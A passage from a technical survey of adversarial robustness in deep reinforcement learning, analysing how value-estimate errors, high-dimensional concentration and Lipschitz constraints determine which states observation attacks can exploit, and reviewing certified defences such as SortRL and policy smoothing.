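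Li and colleagues describe their project as a study of when S_adv shrinks to S_sub as ε goes to zero. It does for the Q in the table. In the theorem, we fix ε before choosing Q, so a smaller ε requires more closely spaced pits. To make a single estimate work for every ε, we could put a pit around every rational number, with lengths that shrink fast enough to keep the total below w. The L_p error would be at most 3w^(1/p), and every state except zero would be vulnerable for every positive ε. A continuous estimate with a very small L_p error can't have this property. If it ranked the wrong action first at points arbitrarily close to every state, then by continuity it could not rank the right action strictly first anywhere, and its error would be large across the line.

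### Does training produce such an estimate?

The theorem shows that a bad Q exists among those with a small L_p error, but it gives no reason to think that training would find it. We placed the pits to suit the attacker, and the same amount of error does much less damage elsewhere.

Suppose we merge the 400 pits into a single pit from 0.5 to 0.5004. The L_1 error is still 0.0012 and the policy is still wrong in 0.02% of states, but the ε-expansion is now only 0.0204 long. Suppose instead that we spread the error evenly, so that Q is off by 0.0003 for each action in every state. Over two actions and a line of length 2, the L_1 error is again 0.0012. Errors of that size can reverse the order of the actions only where the gap is at most 0.0006. The gap near zero is about 20 times the distance from zero, so a reversal can happen only within about 0.00003 of zero.

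| How Q spends an L_1 error of 0.0012 | Suboptimal states | Vulnerable states (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 scattered pits | 0.02% | all except zero |
| One pit of the same total length | 0.02% | 2% |
| Evenly over all states and actions | at most 0.003% | about 1% |

Even with a perfect estimate, about 1% of the line is vulnerable because it lies in the boundary tube. An L_1 error of 0.0012 can therefore add almost no vulnerability or make almost the whole line vulnerable.

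Li and colleagues sometimes claim more than they proved. Commenting on the theorem, they write that when the L_p error is small, "there always exist adversarial examples near almost all states", but the table contains two counterexamples. In their ICML 2024 slides, they state that earlier algorithms "lack robustness due to their use of 1-error", that is, because they minimise an average of absolute errors. The theorem alone can't support this causal claim. It does establish that a small L_p error doesn't guarantee robustness. Such a guarantee requires measuring something else or making further assumptions about Q.

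At the end of the 2025 paper, they acknowledge that their theory mainly addresses the worst case. They leave to future work the question of "how DRL agents converge to vulnerable models" (DRL is deep reinforcement learning), and suggest studying it through feature learning theory, which examines what a network's internal representations come to encode during training.

In one dimension, a network can represent a function as jagged as the 400 pits. A common type of network with a single hidden layer computes a function made of straight pieces, and each hidden unit can add one bend. Q* on this line is also made of straight pieces, with bends only at multiples of 0.01. If we give the pits sloping sides, each needs four bends, so fewer than 2,000 hidden units can represent the whole estimate. The estimate would be continuous, and all states except zero would still be vulnerable. But the weights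 would have to be enormous because the pits are so narrow and steep, and nobody has shown that training on this task would produce such weights.

For larger p, the pits soon become too narrow for a computer to represent. To bring the L_2 error down to 0.0012, each of the 400 pits could be only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ long. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.8 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so most of the pits would fall between two numbers and never affect an action. The theorem holds for every finite p because it assumes a continuum of states.

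Trained policies are fragile. In an example the slides take from Zhang and colleagues, an attack cuts a simulated humanoid's reward from 4,386 to 719. But a loss of reward doesn't show how large S_adv is, because an attacker may need to succeed in only a few critical states, such as those where the robot is about to lose its balance.

The way attackers find misleading observations also suggests that trained networks don't have isolated pits like the ones in the proof. The fast gradient sign method uses the slope of the network's outputs at the true observation. On the line, an agent at 0.8 prefers going right, and this preference weakens closer to 0, so the method would show it 0.79. That point is not in a pit, so the agent would still go right. At 0.81 the method would show it 0.8, with the same result. The attack would fail at every step to the end of the line, because the slope of Q outside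 the pits contains no information about where they are. Against Atari networks, a single step of this kind per frame is often enough to ruin the score, so their misleading observations must often lie in directions that the slope reveals.

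## How a small set of errors grows in many dimensions

In the one-dimensional example, we placed the pits by hand. An Atari policy takes in 28,224 pixel values, and with that many coordinates, a few scattered pits no longer come near every state, though flat sheets of errors still do. For some distributions of states, any set of errors that isn't extremely small lies close to nearly every state, whatever the set's shape.

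### Points and sheets

Suppose that the states fill a cube with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and that the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.01. The states within reach of one point form a box with sides of 0.02. Each box has a volume of 0.02^d, so covering the cube takes 50^d boxes, or about (1/(2ε))^d for other values of ε. That is 50 boxes on a line, 2,500 in the plane and about 10¹⁷ in ten dimensions. If each box contained an error that needed its own network parameters, no network could store the parameters for the ten-dimensional case.

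Now suppose Q is wrong wherever the first coordinate is very close to 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, whatever the other coordinates are. These errors form 50 thin parallel sheets, and every state is within 0.01 of one. The number of sheets is about 1/(2ε) in any dimension. Their total volume is 50 times the thickness of one sheet, so we can make it as small as we like by making the sheets thinner. A network that can represent the pits on a line can also represent these sheets, because the errors depend only on the first coordinate.

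Tilting the sheets can make them even more effective. For example, images of 28,224 independent pixels, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, have an average total brightness of 14,112. The standard deviation is only 48.5, because bright and dark pixels mostly cancel out. An attacker who can change every pixel by 1/255 can change the total by about 111, or 2.28 standard deviations. The attacker can therefore move about 98% of all images onto a single sheet, the set of images whose total brightness is almost exactly 14,112.

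### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

An isoperimetric inequality gives the least that a set of a given size can grow when we expand it. The simplest one to use is for the standard Gaussian distribution, in which the coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let m(A) now be the probability that a random state lies in A, and let A_ε be the ε-expansion of A in Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a single standard normal variable is below x. Then every set A satisfies

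m(A_ε) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(m(A)) + ε ).

The two sides are equal when A is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a policy is wrong in the 0.1% of states whose first coordinate is below −3.09. Expanding this set by ε moves the boundary to −3.09 + ε. The expanded set contains half of all states at ε = 3.09 and 99.9% at ε = 6.18. Any other error set with the same probability grows at least as fast.

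| States with errors | Distance that reaches half of all states | Distance that reaches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 5.42 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 6.18 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 7.84 |

Whether these distances are small depends on the number of dimensions d, even though d does not appear in the inequality. A typical state has a norm of about √d, which is 168 for d = 28,224, so a move of 3.09 is less than 2% of that norm. This effect is called concentration of measure. Reducing the error rate does little to counter it, because doubling the distance from 3.09 to 6.18 would require the error rate to fall from one in a thousand to about three in ten billion.

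The inequality guarantees little growth at short distances. At ε = 0.1, an error set of 0.1% might grow only to 0.14%. The inequality also guarantees no growth for a set of probability zero, though such a set can be close to every point, as the sheets show.

### Inevitability theorems for classifiers

Researchers have used this kind of argument to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. They proved that, for a given error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a round cap. In n dimensions, that distance is about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where p is the accuracy. With 99.9%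 accuracy in 500 dimensions, it is about 0.14.

A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no mistakes on 20 million test points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests of 60 networks with three architectures, the average distance to an error was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate.

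One of these architectures has an ellipsoid as its decision boundary. It classifies every point correctly if its 500 coefficients, one per axis, all lie in a certain range. Trained on a million examples, it got most of the coefficients wrong, yet its estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. For a random point, the errors along different axes cancel out, but an attacker can move the point along an axis whose coefficient is wrong. In this task, training on an average created the vulnerability. Gilmer and colleagues started the network from a perfect solution and trained it further, and the average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose. After 1,000 steps, their attack could find errors.

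*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every "normal Lévy family". In these spaces, if a set contains at least half the probability and we expand it by a distance b, the probability left outside is at most k₁ · exp(−k₂b²n), for constants k₁ and k₂. Spheres, cubes and Gaussian distributions qualify once we rescale them so that typical distances stay near 1 as n grows.

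Their proof has two steps. Choose b so that the share left outside is smaller than the classifier's error rate.

1. Suppose that at least half of all points were further than b from every error. Expanding this safe half by b would cover so much of the space that it would have to include an error. But then a safe point would be within b of an error, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all points are within b of an error.
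2. Since that set contains more than half the probability, expanding it a second time reaches nearly everything.

For a constant error rate, the distance needed to reach an error shrinks like 1/√n. The result also covers attacks that change a few coordinates by any amount, if the coordinates are independent. If a classifier of 28,224 independent pixels is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, changing 625 pixels (2.2%) is enough to cause an error on 99.9% of inputs.

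These two results require the classifier to make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped this requirement by looking at the distance to any point with a different label. Suppose that inputs lie in the unit cube and the classifier assigns label c to at most half of it. Let U be the highest probability density that class c reaches anywhere, where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. With probability at least

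1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

a random input from class c is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an input with another label. (The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, a slip that later work corrected.) For a class spread evenly over half the cube, U = 2, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 98.6%. In 28,224 dimensions, a change of that size averages only about 1.5 brightness levels per pixel.

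The guarantee depends heavily on how we measure distance. If the attacker can change each coordinate by at most ε, as in most attacks on reinforcement learning, Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube is very weak, and they found sets that grow almost as slowly as it allows. Two error sets that each contain 0.1% of the random images described earlier can grow by very different amounts when every pixel can change by up to 1/255. The set of images whose first pixel is darker than 0.001 expands to only 0.5% of the cube, while the set of the darkest images by total brightness expands to about 21%.

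### Does real data behave this way?

Images in a dataset are unlike random points in a cube, since neighbouring pixels are similar and most combinations never occur. Gilmer and colleagues noted this difference and, for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, constructed a set that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The data would therefore allow much more robustness at the same error rate.

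Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real datasets for the error set that grows least. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, they found a set that contained 14.2% of the images and grew to 29.2% when each pixel could change by 8/255. A leading robust classifier of the time had a similar error rate of 12.7%, but attacks of that size raised it to 53.0%. Concentration can't explain the gap between 29.2% and 53.0%. On MNIST the corresponding figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%. These sets show only that the geometry permits such robustness, since nobody had trained a classifier that made its errors there.

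Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. Conversely, a robust classifier exists if every class has such a region and the regions are far enough apart. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem does not rule out robustness for such data, because concentrating a class in a tiny volume makes its density U so high that the theorem's lower bound on the probability falls below zero.

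Real images do seem to be squeezed in this way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volumes that classes occupy in three image datasets at several resolutions. The volumes shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, so the theorem implies nothing about these datasets. Attacks still became easier at higher resolution across the 192 networks they trained, including networks with defences. They leave open whether this comes from the interplay of geometry and data or from the way neural networks are built.

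The number of pixels can't be the whole explanation. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same when we measure it by the average change per pixel. Ordinary networks still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to weak training.

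One version of the argument makes no assumption about the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to a single image, so the noisy copies are Gaussian by construction. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate and the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a typical copy is 5.54 away from the original. By the isoperimetric inequality, at least half of the copies are within 0.23 of an error.

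This bound applies to the noisy copies. The original image would also be 0.23 from an error if the errors formed a half-space, and Ford and colleagues found the nearest error at roughly the distance expected for a half-space in most of their tests. Two-dimensional slices through the space of images often showed an almost straight boundary, with the errors from noise and from attacks in the same connected region. This suggests that the errors of trained classifiers are more like one side of a flat boundary than scattered pockets, which would also explain why an attacker can find them by following the slope of the network's outputs.

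### What carries over to reinforcement learning

There appears to be no published isoperimetric theorem for reinforcement-learning policies. Li and colleagues prove their results by constructing particular estimates and do not address how much an arbitrary suboptimal set must grow.

Shafahi and colleagues' proof also works with actions in place of labels. Suppose that states follow a standard Gaussian distribution and that the policy chooses action a in at most half of them. The policy then chooses other actions in at least half, so by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at most a share 1 − Φ(ε) of states are farther than ε from an observation that makes it choose an action other than a. In the remaining states, if a is the only optimal action, an attacker can make the policy choose a suboptimal one. At ε = 3.09, the states in which a is the only optimal action and the attacker can't do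 this make up at most 0.1% of the total. This holds even for a policy that is greedy with respect to Q*, because another action may be optimal in the state that the altered observation shows.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about the states. A frame of Pong depends on little more than the positions of a ball and two paddles, so the frames that occur in play form a very thin set among all possible images. We therefore can't use a policy's errors on random static to infer how close its errors are to real frames. Many robot tasks also have too few dimensions for concentration to matter. The standard Hopper robot observes 11 numbers, and √11 is about 3.3, so a move of 3.09 would be nearly as large as a typical state. Yet an ordinary Hopper policy loses most of its reward under small perturbations, so high dimension can't be the general explanation for fragile policies.

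Ford and colleagues' argument avoids this problem because it applies to the noise around a single frame. If a policy picks a suboptimal action on 1% of noisy copies of a frame, at least half of the copies are within a Euclidean distance of 2.33 noise standard deviations of such a mistake.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same Gaussian geometry for defence by adding noise to everything the agent observes. The most harm an attacker can then do depends only on the total Euclidean size of the perturbations over an episode. If the noisy agent reaches its goal 99% of the time without an attack, and the perturbations total at most one noise standard deviation, it still succeeds under attack with probability at least Φ(2.33 − 1), or about 90%.

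## Uniform closeness and smoothness: when the gap closes

The estimate with 400 pits has a tiny L_1 error but a sup-norm error of 3. In the second part of their theorem, Li and colleagues prove that a small sup-norm error rules out such estimates in the same MDP. A limit on how steeply Q can change also rules them out, even if we know only the average error.

### The second part of the theorem

Suppose that on the line from −1 to 1, Q never differs from Q* by more than δ, where δ is at most k. Then

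m(S_sub) ≤ 2δ/k and m(S_adv) ≤ 2ε + 2δ/k.

The proof uses the fact that the gap in state s is greater than 2k|s|. If s > δ/k, the gap is greater than 2δ. The error can lower the value of going right by at most δ and raise the value of going left by at most δ, so going right stays ahead:

Q(s, right) ≥ Q*(s, right) − δ > Q*(s, left) + δ ≥ Q(s, left).

The same holds on the other side of zero with left and right swapped, so every mistake lies within δ/k of zero. To mislead an agent in a state s > 0, the attacker has to show it a point where the policy goes left. No such point lies beyond δ/k, and the attacker can only reach points within ε of s, so the attack can succeed only if s is at most ε + δ/k.

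With k = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, at most 0.1% of the line is suboptimal and at most 1.1% is vulnerable. In the worked example, with γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.01, much larger errors do little harm because the gap near zero is about 20|s| instead of 2|s|. With δ = 0.1, all mistakes are within 0.01 of zero and all vulnerable states are within 0.02, so at most 2% of the line is vulnerable, compared with the theorem's bound of 11%.

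The term 2ε remains when δ = 0 because it comes from the boundary tube around zero, and changing the estimate cannot remove it. If a policy goes left below some point c and right above it, where c is less than ε from zero, the attacker can mislead it everywhere between c − ε and c + ε. This interval has length 2ε wherever c is. If the policy switches several times near zero, the vulnerable stretch gets longer. Li and colleagues state that m(S_adv) equals 2ε + O(δ) but prove only the upper bound. This argument proves the lower bound when δ/k is less than ε.

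The statement also needs a small correction, because the sup norm ignores sets of measure zero and so doesn't detect errors that occur only at the rationals. The proof works if the error is at most δ in every state, or if Q and Q* are continuous, as they are when a neural network learns this task.

### Errors smaller than half the gap

The same comparison works in any MDP with finitely many actions. Fix a state s and suppose that at every observation within ε of s, the largest error of Q is less than half the action gap at that observation. The greedy policy then chooses an action that is optimal for the observation it receives. The attacker can cause a suboptimal choice in s only by showing an observation for which a different action is best, which is possible only if s lies in the boundary tube.

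When there are finitely many states, a single error bound can work for all of them. *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves that the greedy policy is optimal in every state if the optimal policy is unique and the sup-norm error is less than half the smallest gap. In a continuous state space, the smallest gap is usually zero. If Q* is continuous and different actions are best in different parts of a connected space, the gap shrinks to zero where those parts meet. No positive error bound then guarantees that the greedy action is optimal in every state, so we have to compare errors with gaps locally.

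### Is a small sup-norm error necessary?

A robust policy need not have a small sup-norm error, and the theorem that Li and colleagues call the "necessity" of the L∞ norm doesn't show otherwise.

Suppose an estimate on the line assigns the value s to going right and −s to going left. With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, the true value of going right at s = 1 is 10, so the estimate is off by 9, three times the sup-norm error of the pits. But it ranks the actions correctly everywhere, so an attacker can mislead its greedy policy only within ε of zero, exactly as with Q*.

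Many other errors are equally harmless. In any state, we can add the same amount to every action's value, or multiply all the values by the same positive number, without changing which action has the highest value. "Necessary" is accurate only in the sense that, if all we know about Q is one of its L_p errors, only p = ∞ can give a guarantee.

Some training methods deliberately learn values that differ from Q*. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) introduced replacements for the Bellman update that preserve optimal behaviour but widen the gap in value between the best action and the others. This made greedy policies perform much better in its experiments. The penalty in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) is designed to help preserve the order of the actions under attack by reducing the overlap between the ranges of values that different actions can take when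 the observation changes.

Continuous actions, such as motor torques, have no gap, because some suboptimal actions are arbitrarily close in value to the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) instead assumes that Q* falls by at least g · r^p at distance r from the nearest optimal action. Suppose that the error in the estimate of Q* changes by at most Λ · r^q between actions a distance r apart, with q < p. The greedy action then lies within (Λ/g)^(1/(p−q)) of an optimal one. With p = 2 and q = 1, that distance is Λ/g and the value lost is at most Λ²/g. Even a large error causes no loss if it is equal for all actions, because then Λ = 0.

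### From average error to largest error

A high, narrow spike needs steep sides. If we limit the slope of the error, we can therefore bound its peak using its average.

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving a distance r changes its value by at most Lr. Suppose the states fill the cube [0, 1]^d, distance is the largest change in any coordinate, and Q − Q* is L-Lipschitz in the state for each action. Let M be the maximum error for one action.

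1. Within a distance M/(2L) of the peak, the error is still at least M/2.
2. The part of the cube within that distance has a volume of at least (M/(2L))^d, even if the peak is in a corner. (If M/(2L) is greater than 1, the error is at least M/2 everywhere, so M is at most 2δ.)
3. The L_p error δ therefore satisfies δ^p ≥ (M/2)^p · (M/(2L))^d.

Solving for M gives

M ≤ 2 · L^(d/(p+d)) · δ^(p/(p+d)).

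This is a standard tool in the study of differential equations, where *Ergodic behavior of control and mean field games problems depending on acceleration* (2020) uses the same half-peak argument for p = 2. For p = 1, following the error all the way down from its peak improves the bound slightly, to ((d + 1) · L^d · δ)^(1/(d+1)). A pyramid-shaped spike in a corner of the cube attains this value, so no better guarantee is possible under these assumptions. For L = 1, it gives:

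| Dimensions d | Exponent of δ | Largest possible error when δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ that guarantees an error of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.0014 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 11 (as in Hopper) | 1/12 | 0.39 | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| 100 | 1/101 | 0.91 | 10⁻²⁰⁴ |

In 100 dimensions, the bound is almost useless. With L = 1, an error that is zero at some point in the cube can't exceed 1 anywhere else, and an average error of one millionth lowers that limit only to 0.91. Using p = 2 raises the exponent only from 1/101 to 1/51.

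More smoothness would help. *Uniqueness of blowups and Lojasiewicz inequalities* (2013) gives a version for p = 1 with bounded k-th derivatives and exponent k/(k + d). In 100 dimensions, an exponent of 1/2 would require bounded hundredth derivatives. Common piecewise-linear networks don't even have a second derivative at their bends.

### Smoothness without the sup norm

The bound is weak because it guards against a single spike in the error, which would be of little use to an attacker. In 100 dimensions, a spike of height 0.01 and slope 1 fits into a box with sides of 0.02. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to ε = 0.01 can reach that box from only about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the unit cube. We can bound the fraction of vulnerable states without bounding the largest error.

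Suppose that Q itself is L_Q-Lipschitz, so that the attacker can change each of its values by at most L_Q · ε. Let s be a vulnerable state with an optimal action a*, and let s′ be an observation that makes the policy choose a suboptimal action a. At s′, Q values a at least as highly as a*. At s, Q can therefore put a* ahead by at most 2L_Q · ε. The true lead of a* is at least the gap, and the error e(s) can hide at most 2e(s) of it. So in every vulnerable state,

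gap(s) ≤ 2e(s) + 2L_Q · ε.

The same threshold argument as for S_sub then gives, for any t > 0,

m(S_adv) ≤ m(gap ≤ 2t + 2L_Q · ε) + (δ/t)^p.

When ε = 0, this is the earlier bound on m(S_sub). An attack only adds 2L_Q · ε to the gap that a state needs to be safe. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound, which includes the boundary tube.

On the line with γ = 0.9, the steepest slope of Q* is 10. Suppose Q is no steeper and has an L_1 error of 0.0012, the same as with the 400 pits. With ε = 0.01 and t = 0.0245, at most 6% of the line is vulnerable. The pits can exceed this limit only because they are so steep. Each is 3 deep and a millionth wide, so even with sloping sides, its steepest slope would be at least 6 million.

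The inequality also implies that if a policy is vulnerable in a state where Q is nearly exact, L_Q must be at least about gap/(2ε). For an attack of one brightness level, with ε = 1/255, that is about 127 times the gap. L_Q can be this large even if the network doesn't depend much on any one pixel, because the attacker can change every pixel at once and the effects add up. If a value changes by only 0.01 when any one pixel goes from black to white, the combined slope over the 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 image is about 71, and changing every pixel by one brightness level can shift the value by 0.28. The number of dimensions can therefore still matter through L_Q.

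Li and colleagues show that training targets are smooth if the rewards and the probabilities of the next states change gradually with the state, because one exact Bellman update then turns any bounded estimate into a Lipschitz one. They intend this condition for control tasks that follow physical laws. But it requires nearby states to have overlapping distributions of next states, so it fails when transitions are deterministic and nearby states lead to different points. For example, it fails on their own line, even though Q* is Lipschitz there. Even when the target is smooth, a network trained on it may not be smooth between the training examples.

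### Lipschitz policy networks

One remedy is to build the limit into the network. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) does this with SortRL. The network scores each action, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. Each unit adds trainable offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and forms a weighted sum with fixed weights that add up to at most 1. None of these steps can amplify the largest change in the input, so changing every pixel by up to ε changes each score by at most ε.

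The lead of the highest score over the second highest can then shrink by at most 2ε. If the lead is greater than 2ε, no attack within that limit can change the action. Checking this takes one run of the network, without searching for attacks. For ε = 5/255, a lead of 0.04 is enough.

Nie and colleagues did not train the network by reinforcement learning, because its layers need a normalisation that becomes unstable when the distribution of observations keeps changing. Instead, they trained an ordinary policy, recorded its actions on 100,000 game frames and taught the new network to imitate them with a wide lead. They tested it with ten-step projected gradient descent:

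| Game | Standard DQN, ε = 1/255 | SortRL, no attack | SortRL, ε = 5/255 | Best earlier method, ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.0 | 33.9 | 33.9 | 29.1 |
| BankHeist | 29.5 | 1,323.8 | 1,317.8 | 1,182.5 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 43,697 | 40,905 | 31,545 |

These game scores depend on how strong the attack was, but the top action's lead over the runner-up can guarantee that no perturbation of a given size changes the policy's choice. At ε = 1/255, this certified at least 99.6% of the actions in every game. On Freeway, the score still fell to 27.2 at ε = 20/255, though the best earlier method scored 21.2. Even without an attack, the new policies did slightly worse than their teachers on two simple control tasks, MountainCar and LunarLander. Nie and colleagues suggest that making the policy smoother may have limited what it could represent.

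Their formal goal is for the preferred action's score to lead by at least 2ε in every state. On a connected state space, only a policy that always takes the same action can meet this goal, because continuous scores must tie wherever the preferred action changes. Frames that occur in a game can be far enough apart that the ties fall between them, which may be why every action the network took in Pong could be certified.

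SortRL is also a practical example of robustness without closeness to Q*. Each of its scores can vary by at most 1 over all possible images, whereas Q* can vary far more. A small slope alone does not protect a policy. Dividing an ordinary DQN's values by 1,000 would make it 1,000 times less steep, but the best action's lead over the others would shrink by the same factor, so its actions would be exactly as easy to change.

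Later work tries to make the limits less restrictive. A common approach bounds the slope of each layer separately and multiplies the bounds, but the product can be far above the network's true slope, so the network ends up flatter than it needs to be. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) compares such layers with "Sandwich" layers, which can be steep individually as long as the whole network stays within the limit. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that deleting weights never worsens a bound of this kind. Despite the paper's title, the proof doesn't show that the pruned policy is harder to fool, because the bound can be loose and a more accurate local measure can get worse.

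*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) limits the slope of policies that learn by imitating recorded behaviour, and relates the slope to how much return an attacker can take away. It cautions that a policy with a large Lipschitz constant may still be robust. The constant is the policy's steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from any state the agent visits.

Averaging a bounded value function over Gaussian noise makes it smooth without a special architecture. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses the fact that the average of values between l and u under noise of standard deviation σ is Lipschitz with constant √(2/π) · (u − l)/σ. For values between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.1, the constant is about 8. If the best action's averaged value leads the next by 0.5, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below 0.031 can change the choice. Spread evenly over 7,056 pixels,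 a perturbation of that length changes each pixel by about a tenth of a brightness level. A sharper bound in the same work roughly doubles the distance if the two averages are 0.75 and 0.25.

In robotics, where actions are continuous, a Lipschitz limit directly bounds how much a command can change with the observation. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier studies of humanoid robots used such limits mainly to prevent oscillation, and typically applied the same limit to every direction of the observation. For stochastic policies, researchers often impose the limit as a training penalty on the slope, which encourages smoothness but doesn't guarantee it.

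## Observations that change which action is best

An attacker can mislead a greedy policy by showing it an observation at which Q ranks the actions wrongly, or one that belongs to a different state where another action is best. More accurate values would prevent the first attack but not the second, because the policy would still choose the best action for the state it was shown rather than the state it is in.

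If the agent knows Q* exactly and every state has a single best action, the vulnerable states are exactly those in the boundary tube. On the line with ε = 0.01, the tube covers 1% of the states. In the four-cell corridor, it consists of cells 1 and 2, where the attacker trapped the agent.

Li and colleagues argue that the tube is negligible in complex tasks. If so, nearly all vulnerability comes from errors in Q, and an agent could become robust without giving up any return. Zhang and colleagues had earlier pointed to a conflict between robustness and return, using a counterexample small enough to work through by hand.

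### An example with no optimal robust policy

An optimal robust policy is one whose return under its own worst adversary is the highest possible from every state at once. The counterexample has three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions. The agent can stay where it is or move on, from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. Moving out of S1 pays 1, staying in S2 or S3 pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker can report any of the three states. (The printed list of transitions contains slips, but this version reproduces all the published values.)

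Without an attack, the agent should move out of S1 and then stay in S2 forever. It earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. The attacker can ruin this policy by reporting S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is anywhere else. The agent then always takes the wrong action, staying in S1 and moving when it is in any other state, and it never earns anything.

Other policies do better under attack:

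| Policy | Attacked return from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Zhang and colleagues use the second and fourth rows for their proof. A policy that is best from every state would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, which requires it to stay whatever the attacker reports. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from S1, where a coin flip earns 50.

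The attacker can report S1 at every step, whatever the true state, and the agent then behaves as if it had no sensors. So no policy that reacts only to the current observation can beat the best policy that ignores observations, and we only need to choose the probability of staying. The best probability is 1 from S2 and S3 but about 0.9 from S1, and the agent can't use both because it doesn't know which state it is in.

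In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomized one. Here, six of the eight deterministic policies depend on the observation, and all six earn 0 from every state. Of the other two, one always stays and one always moves, and each earns less than the coin flip from at least one of the three states.

The corridor has the same conflict on a smaller scale, because no policy is best under attack from both cell 1 and cell 2. A policy can earn at most 8 from cell 1, and under attack it earns this only if it goes left whether cell 1 or cell 2 is reported. The attacker can also make either report when the agent is in cell 2, so such a policy goes left there too and earns at most 7.2. A policy that always goes right earns 8.1 from cell 2 but only 7.29 from cell 1.

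Zhang and colleagues concluded that the classic definition of optimality probably doesn't suit these problems. They suggested looking for another definition or for policies that use the history of observations.

### When the optimal policy is also robust

Li and colleagues replied in 2024 that the states which cause the trouble are exceptional, and that the theory becomes much cleaner without them. Recall that B(s) is the set of observations the attacker may show in state s, and A*(s) the set of optimal actions there. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of s as

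B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : A*(s′) = A*(s) }.

The set B*(s) contains the permitted observations that have the same best actions as the true state s. The consistency assumption is that B*(s) = B(s) for every state s, which means that the boundary tube is empty.

In 2025, Li and colleagues replaced the assumption, which was a condition on the environment, with a rule for the attacker. Their new decision problem, the intrinsic state-adversarial MDP, differs from an SA-MDP only in that the attacker must choose its observation from B*(s). They prove for both versions that the ordinary optimal policy is also an optimal robust policy, and that attacks do not reduce its return.

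Their proof uses what they call the consistent adversarial robust operator, which takes an estimate Q and returns a new one. In the 2024 version, with g(s″) for the action that Q ranks highest at the observation s″, it is

(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ min over s″ in B(s′) of Q(s′, g(s″)) ].

This resembles the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, except that the agent picks its next action from the observation s″, while the attacker picks s″ to make that action as bad as possible in the true next state s′. (The 2025 definition has s′ in both places. That would remove the attacker's influence altogether, so it must be a misprint.)

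The proof then has three steps.

1. Apply the operator to Q*. Every observation the attacker may show has the same optimal actions as s′, so g(s″) is optimal in s′ and Q*(s′, g(s″)) is the maximum of Q* there. The minimum is over equal numbers and has no effect. What remains is the Bellman optimality equation, so T Q* = Q*.
2. Fix the greedy policy of Q* and its strongest attacker. The return of a fixed policy under a fixed attacker satisfies an equation with exactly one solution, because γ is less than 1. By step 1, Q* is a solution. So the attacked return of the greedy policy is Q* itself.
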